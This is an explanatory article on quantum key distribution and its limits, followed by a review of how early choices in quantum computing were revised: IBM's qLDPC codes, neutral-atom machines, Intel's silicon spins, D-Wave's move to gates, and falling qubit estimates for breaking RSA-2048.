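Quantum key distribution (QKD) does not rely on any of these mathematical puzzles to keep a key secret. In the best-known version, the sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, choosing at random between two ways of encoding each one. The receiver also chooses at random between two ways of measuring each particle. They then compare their choices over an ordinary line and keep only the bits for which the choices matched. An eavesdropper who measures every particle also has to guess which way to measure it, and guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess gives the receiver a random result, which is wrong half the time, so a quarter of the bits the sender and receiver keep will disagree. By comparing a sample of those bits, they can detect the eavesdropper and throw away the key.

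The method needs special equipment and has limited range. About 99% of the light is lost in 100 kilometres of ordinary optical fibre, and the equipment cannot amplify a quantum signal without disturbing it. Over 500 kilometres only one particle of light in 10 billion arrives, so a sender that emits a billion a second would get one through about every ten seconds. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai therefore has 32 stations, which pass the key along. Each intermediate station holds the key, so anyone who takes one over can read the messages.

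China has gone furthest with these networks, which connect government offices and banks, and according to Ferrazzini it is also working with Russia and other BRICS countries. South Korea has built a network for government offices, and the EU is developing one that will cover all its members. Private business leans towards post-quantum cryptography instead. *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* found 239 companies in that field, and the largest group, 59, is in the United States.

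Several Western security agencies advise against relying on quantum key distribution (QKD). The NSA does not support QKD for the networks it protects, and Britain's cyber security agency does not endorse it for government or military use. In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies said jointly that QKD suited only niche uses and that post-quantum cryptography should come first. QKD does not verify who is at the other end of the line, so users still need signatures or a secret they already share. An attacker can also stop the service by disturbing the line. Real equipment has flaws that are absent from the theory, and fixing them may mean replacing hardware.

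A recording of a QKD transmission is useless later, however good mathematics or computers become, provided that the equipment worked properly and the relay stations were secure at the time. This advantage matters more after the lattice results. A government that must send secrets a short distance and protect them for 50 years might reasonably pay for it. For most users, a second post-quantum scheme such as HQC is a cheaper precaution, since they can install and remove it as software. The owners of a quantum network cannot recover the cost of its stations and detectors, which gives them a reason to keep using it even if post-quantum encryption proves secure.

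## 2021–2026: which early choices in quantum computing have been reversed

Most warnings about lock-in in quantum computing concern the choice of qubit. In *Navigating the Quantum Divide(s)*, Gercek and Seskir expect buyers and builders to drift towards one kind of hardware until they reach a tipping point, after which earlier investment in the other kinds quickly becomes "mostly sunken cost". If the winner has also started a cycle of sales and improvement like silicon's, new investment in its rivals is mostly wasted too. They compare the losers to a firm that owned a large vacuum tube factory in the mid-1950s.

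Gercek and Seskir's argument depends on a condition, taken from the economist Paul Stoneman, that adopting two technologies together adds less profit than the two would add separately. Technologies that do the same job meet this condition, but kinds of qubit that suit different jobs may not. Gercek and Seskir do not predict which kind will win, and they think today's superconducting machines may one day seem as archaic as vacuum tubes.

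*Towards Supporting Quantum Grassroots Organizations in ASEAN* forecasts that money and research will keep going to superconducting circuits, which implies that catching up will become increasingly expensive for every other approach. The main evidence is the lead that Google's Willow chip gave those circuits, and there are no figures for the cost of catching up.

Both papers are forecasts, but we can check them against four early choices: the error-correcting code, the kind of qubit, the type of machine and the number of qubits builders thought they would need.

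### IBM's new code

IBM spent the mid-2010s designing chips for the surface code and began looking for alternatives around 2019. According to Slashdot's *IBM Says It's Cracked Quantum Error Correction*, which reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, Jay Gambetta called the hardware that the surface code would need an "engineering pipe dream". The code needed roughly 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, so a useful machine would have been enormous. Gambetta was giving up a layout he had helped design in 2015.

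He and five other IBM researchers also proposed a replacement, in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* (Bravyi, Cross and colleagues, 2023). Their code belongs to the quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) family. In these codes, each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit is in only a few checks, but the qubits in a check can be far apart. Researchers had believed that these codes would beat the surface code only in machines with more than 10,000 physical qubits.

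IBM's code needs fewer physical qubits per logical qubit because it has fewer independent checks for the same number of data qubits. Each independent check removes one qubit's worth of freedom from the data qubits, which leaves a surface code of any size with just one logical qubit. IBM's code has 144 data qubits and 144 checks, but 12 of the checks are redundant, so 132 are independent and 12 logical qubits remain.

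With a helper qubit for every check, the code takes 288 physical qubits. Twelve distance-11 surface-code patches would take 12 × 241, or 2,892, consistent with Bravyi and colleagues' estimate of nearly 3,000. In their simulations, with a physical error rate of 0.1%, the 288-qubit block of 12 logical qubits failed about once in five million cycles.

The drawback is that each qubit connects to six others instead of four, and two of the six are far away, so the wires would cross on a flat chip. Bravyi and colleagues showed that the connections divide into two sets with no crossings within either, so one set could go above the qubits and the other below.

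Chips with long connections between qubits are still hard to make. *Efficient Routing of Quantum LDPC Codes on Programmable 2D Toric Architectures* (2026) reports 324 long connections, some spanning about 23 qubit positions. *Routing Codes* (2026) lists the problems that extra wiring causes on superconducting chips: signals leak between wires, the qubits run out of distinct frequencies, and more of them end up in unwanted energy levels. According to the abstract of IBM Research's talk *Toward realization of quantum LDPC devices*, the saving in qubits comes "at the expense of device complexity".

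Switching therefore mostly required new engineering from IBM. In its 2025 plan, IBM acknowledged that the code needed more connections than its chips had. It set out to develop couplers between distant qubits on one chip, couplers between chips, and a faster decoder. Its experimental Loon chip was the first to combine the new parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack*, and the decoder took less than 480 nanoseconds, a target IBM reached a year early. In August, IBM (2026) also changed its refrigeration, joining two cooling modules, each with up to 12 times the wiring space of its most widely used systems.

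IBM kept its transmons, chip-making methods, software and staff through the change. The new design is also easier to manufacture. In The Quantum Insider's *IBM Quantum CTO Says Codes And Commitment Are Critical* (2025), IBM's Oliver Dial describes the block of roughly 300 physical qubits as a "repeating unit cell" that engineers can build and test separately. IBM paid for the change itself but had no large surface-code machine to scrap, whereas ten years later it might have had to write off a factory.

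### How far the new codes have come

Nobody has yet reported running the 144-qubit code on a superconducting chip. The closest experiment, *Demonstration of low-overhead quantum error correction codes* (2025), used a smaller related code with 18 data qubits. Only 14 of its 18 checks are independent, so it holds four logical qubits and fits on a 32-qubit chip. According to *Efficient Routing of Quantum LDPC Codes on Programmable 2D Toric Architectures*, the best published version lost each logical qubit with a probability of about 8% per cycle. Its two-qubit gates failed 0.98% of the time, and the larger code needs a rate below about 0.65% to be worth using at all.

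Tham, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, ran eight codes with very different connections on a single IonQ trapped-ion machine, with no new hardware. One of them, similar to the code in the superconducting experiment, encoded four logical qubits in 18 physical ones and had an error rate up to nine times lower. Some of its logical qubits held their state as long as the physical ions did, or slightly longer.

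Quantinuum has since computed with a high-rate code. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes eight logical qubits encoded in 30 data qubits on Helios, at a distance of only 3. Eight surface-code patches of the same distance would need 72 data qubits. The machine performed some logical gates by rearranging or folding the code, and the rest by using magic states from a separate seven-qubit code.

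Moving away from the surface code takes years of work on wiring for superconducting circuits but almost no work for ions, because any ion can interact with any other. IBM's discovery of a better code therefore also helped its competitors, and it weakened one reason to prefer chips with fixed connections.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether IBM is on schedule. IBM (2025) expected Kookaburra, the first chip to combine a qLDPC memory with logic, in 2026. It did not mention Kookaburra when it reported progress in August 2026, though it kept its 2029 target for Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago encoded 70 logical qubits for a calculation that took about 15 minutes, but IBM described the scheme only as a "new error correction method", so the experiment is not clear evidence of progress with qLDPC codes.

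The links between chips are further from ready than IBM's headline figure suggests. IBM moved states between two chips with 99.4% fidelity, against a target of 99.9% (Dotson, 2026, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*). PostQuantum's *IBM Connected Two Quantum Cryostats* (2026) corrected its coverage of a similar figure because that figure described a transfer between the two ends of a coupler. Gates between computing qubits on different chips averaged 94.75% fidelity, and the best link reached 96.42%. That average error, above 5%, is several times the code's threshold, although a design can tolerate worse gates between modules than within them.

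The tenfold saving applies to storing information, and *Certified decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2026) calls the comparison less clear once logical operations are included. The twelve logical qubits in a block can also fail together. The smaller code's failure rate of one in five million cycles is too high for the largest algorithms. Bravyi and colleagues estimated that a version with 576 physical qubits would fail about twice in a trillion cycles, but it needs 48 physical qubits per logical one, twice as many as the smaller code. PostQuantum's *IBM's Concatenated Gross Code Reaches the Teraquop Regime* (2026) describes another approach, in which IBM researchers placed the smaller code inside a second code. The surface code still needs many more qubits for storage than either approach.

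Other researchers are looking for codes that are easier to adopt. *Bunny Codes* (2026) uses a gate that swaps two qubits while it checks them, so distant qubits can interact without long wires. These codes run on the existing grid and hold about twice as many logical qubits as the surface code. *Routing Codes* allows short, parallel extra connections and reduces the number of physical qubits about eightfold. Both results come from simulations. Like Spain's adjustable train wheels, these codes give up part of the benefit of a full conversion to avoid most of the changes it requires.

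IBM has also kept the old option of the surface code open, because the square grid of its Nighthawk chips suits it. The patches in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* needed no extra swaps, but results varied widely across the chip. Across 88 positions of the smallest patch, the chance of an error over five rounds ranged from 3.4% to 17.2% for one kind of stored state.

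### Neutral atoms, and Google's second approach

Neutral atoms became a serious competitor in quantum hardware relatively late. In December 2023 a team led by Harvard, working with the start-up QuEra, made up to 48 logical qubits from 280 atoms. In 2025 Harvard physicists kept an array of about 3,000 atoms running for more than two hours by replacing the ones that escaped. The same year, using up to 448 atoms, they found that a larger surface code cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. Google had reported the same factor in 2024, though the atom experiment ran only four rounds of error checks.

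Atom-based machines caught up with superconducting ones for reasons that Arthur's model leaves out. One laser beam can drive gates on many atoms at once, so the control hardware does not grow in proportion to the number of qubits. Builders could also borrow lasers, vacuum chambers and methods from atomic clocks and basic cold-atom research. Superconducting machines had hardly any installed base to displace, because people use quantum computers over the internet for experiments and can try an atom machine without throwing anything away. Public agencies such as DARPA, and later private investors, funded this progress.

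Movable atoms also suit the new codes. *Rate-1/2 Quantum LDPC Codes for Multi-tier Superconducting Hardware* (2026) explains that researchers had proposed the densest codes, with one logical qubit for every two data qubits, mainly for neutral atoms, because lasers can bring distant atoms together. In April 2026, QuEra, Harvard and MIT estimated that such a code would have an error rate of about one in a trillion, according to Quantum Computing Report's *QuEra, Harvard and MIT Demonstrate 2:1 Physical-to-Logical Qubit Ratio* (2026). That estimate is for memory, and they still have to work out a full set of logical gates. A proposed superconducting version would encode 4,348 logical qubits in 8,688 data qubits on chips with several layers of wiring.

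In March 2026 Google, which had already invested in QuEra, announced that it would build neutral-atom computers itself. It expected long computations to be easier to run on superconducting chips, because a chip completes an error-correction cycle in about a microsecond, while an atom machine takes about a millisecond. But it expected qubits to be easier to add to atom arrays, which already have far more of them and allow any two atoms to interact.

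Google's new programme needs its own lasers and vacuum equipment, and Google hired the physicist Adam Kaufman to lead it in Boulder, Colorado. The programme can use Google's simulations, decoders and experience with error-correcting codes, but not its chip factory or refrigerators. Google's parent company, which has ample income from advertising, pays for it.

This counts against the Southeast Asian forecast in particular. Google's chip was the main evidence that money would keep flowing towards superconducting circuits, and Google is now spending some of its money on a rival technology. Google's expectation that the two technologies will be good at different things also casts doubt on the condition that Gercek and Seskir borrowed from Stoneman. Even if Google is wrong about that, the second programme would still be a sensible hedge for a firm that does not think the contest has been decided.

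### Silicon spins and Intel's change of qubit

Intel went further and changed its type of qubit. It made a 17-qubit superconducting chip in 2017 and announced one with 49 qubits in January 2018. It then concentrated on silicon spin qubits, and in 2023 released a chip with 12. The drop from 49 qubits to 12 was a retreat in the short run, but a spin qubit resembles a transistor, so Intel could make it with the equipment and skills it already had. Its superconducting work had little in common with its main business. Intel's earlier investment in ordinary chips therefore led it to abandon the leading kind of qubit.

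Intel could still use its cold-testing equipment and the control chips it had developed for low temperatures. It bore the loss, which was small by its standards, since no customers depended on its superconducting chips.

Silicon's best recent results are in gate accuracy. In 2025 Diraq, an Australian company, and the Belgian research centre imec reported two-qubit gates above 99% accuracy on chips from a production line that uses the same wafer size as modern factories. Another Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, built an 11-qubit device from phosphorus atoms placed in silicon, with two-qubit gates up to 99.9% accurate. Quantum Motion installed a silicon machine at Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre in 2025.

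These figures are comparable with those of superconducting circuits, but silicon spin devices are about a tenth of the size. Silicon spins trailed the leading approaches for a long time and survived because firms and governments kept funding them, but they have not yet displaced any other approach.

### D-Wave adds gates

D-Wave, founded in Canada in 1999, made its early choice about the type of machine. Its annealers look for the settings that make this quantity as small as possible:

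E = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Each sᵢ is a qubit's final value, either +1 or −1. The user sets the numbers h and J so that the lowest E corresponds to the best solution to a problem, such as the best staff schedule. The machine gradually turns on the h and J terms. It has no gates, so it cannot run Shor's algorithm.

Annealing needs less precise control than gates do, which let D-Wave sell machines early. The American defence firm Lockheed Martin bought one with 128 qubits in 2011, when gate-based computers had only a handful. But gates are better suited to problems such as simulating molecules, and in October 2021 D-Wave announced that it would build gate-based computers as well. It has continued to build annealers, and its 2025 model has more than 4,400 qubits.

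In January 2026 D-Wave agreed to buy Quantum Circuits, a company that came out of the Yale laboratories where the transmon was invented, for $550 million, more than half of it in D-Wave shares. The price was about 60 times D-Wave's 2024 revenue, an indication of how much changing course can cost a small company. Quantum Circuits stores each qubit in a pair of resonators, which makes it possible to locate the most common fault, a lost microwave photon. Errors are much easier to correct when their location is known.

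D-Wave's refrigerators and its experience of making superconducting chips carried over, as did its method of controlling many qubits through a few wires, which it has now used on gate-type qubits. Shareholders bore most of the cost, because the new shares diluted their holdings. The US government is paying for part of the work through the award that covers both types of machine. D-Wave could afford the purchase only because investors valued its shares highly.

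D-Wave still sells annealers and is developing larger ones, so it has added a second path without leaving the first.

### The shrinking target

A company that chooses a type of qubit is also guessing how many it will need. The usual measure is how many physical qubits Shor's algorithm would need to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that uses a 2,048-bit number. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware, including an error rate of 0.1%, a cycle of one microsecond and connections only between neighbouring qubits.

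The reduction came from three theoretical changes. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, stored idle logical qubits more densely, and used less space to prepare magic states. In February 2026 the Australian start-up Iceberg Quantum replaced the surface code with qLDPC codes and lowered the estimate to below 100,000 physical qubits.

| Year | Estimate by | Physical qubits | Code |
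|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues (for 2,000 bits) | About 1 billion | Surface code |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | Surface code |
| 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Surface code, with denser storage |
| 2026 | Iceberg Quantum | Under 100,000 | qLDPC |

In March 2026, a team from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that a neutral-atom computer with as few as 10,000 atoms could run Shor's algorithm at a size that threatens real encryption. With 26,000 atoms, breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take a few days, and breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times longer. Oratomic intends to build such machines, so it benefits from a low estimate. The same month, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The 26,000-atom machine would need about a twentieth as many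 qubits but take hundreds of times as long.

The lower estimates of how many qubits are needed change which hardware looks promising. When the target was 20 million, hardware that factories could mass-produce had the advantage, which was the main argument for silicon spins and photons. At 100,000 or fewer, the ability to connect distant qubits matters more, and the 6,100 atoms that Caltech has held in one array look closer to the target, though they are still a long way from a working computer.

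Superconducting circuits are still faster than atom-based machines. A program that takes a week at one microsecond per cycle would take about 19 years at one millisecond per cycle. Atom designs therefore have to save cycles as well as qubits, by using fewer rounds of checks per logical gate and running more gates at once.

Theorists can easily drop an old estimate, and Shor's algorithm itself stays the same. The change is harder on those who planned around the old number. Organisations replacing their encryption have less time than they thought, and companies that raised money to manufacture millions of qubits have lost some of their advantage. The new estimates are only calculations, though, and they assume that engineers can keep error rates at 0.1% in machines much larger than any that exist.

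### What has stayed the same

The surface code is still the usual choice for superconducting machines. *Developments in superconducting erasure qubits for hardware-efficient quantum error correction* (2026) calls it dominant. Engineers have standard methods for computing with the surface code, while methods for qLDPC codes are recent and less settled. The error-correction company Riverlane described qLDPC codes as "high risk, high reward" in both 2024 and 2025. IBM has committed to them, but there is not yet evidence that they work on its chips.

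IBM and Google also still build their main machines from transmons, although IBM has changed its error-correcting code and Google has added atomic qubits to its work. Gates remain the common way to describe a quantum computation, and D-Wave moved closer to that convention with its purchase.

Companies founded around one kind of qubit have mostly stayed with it. IonQ and Quantinuum still use ions, and Rigetti still uses superconducting circuits. IonQ did change how it controls its ions when it bought Oxford Ionics, whose chips perform gates with electronics instead of lasers, but that is a change within the same approach. IBM, Google and Intel could fund a change of direction from their other businesses. A start-up funded to develop one kind of qubit has no such income, and for now its best protection against a wrong choice may be to sell itself to a firm that chose a different kind.
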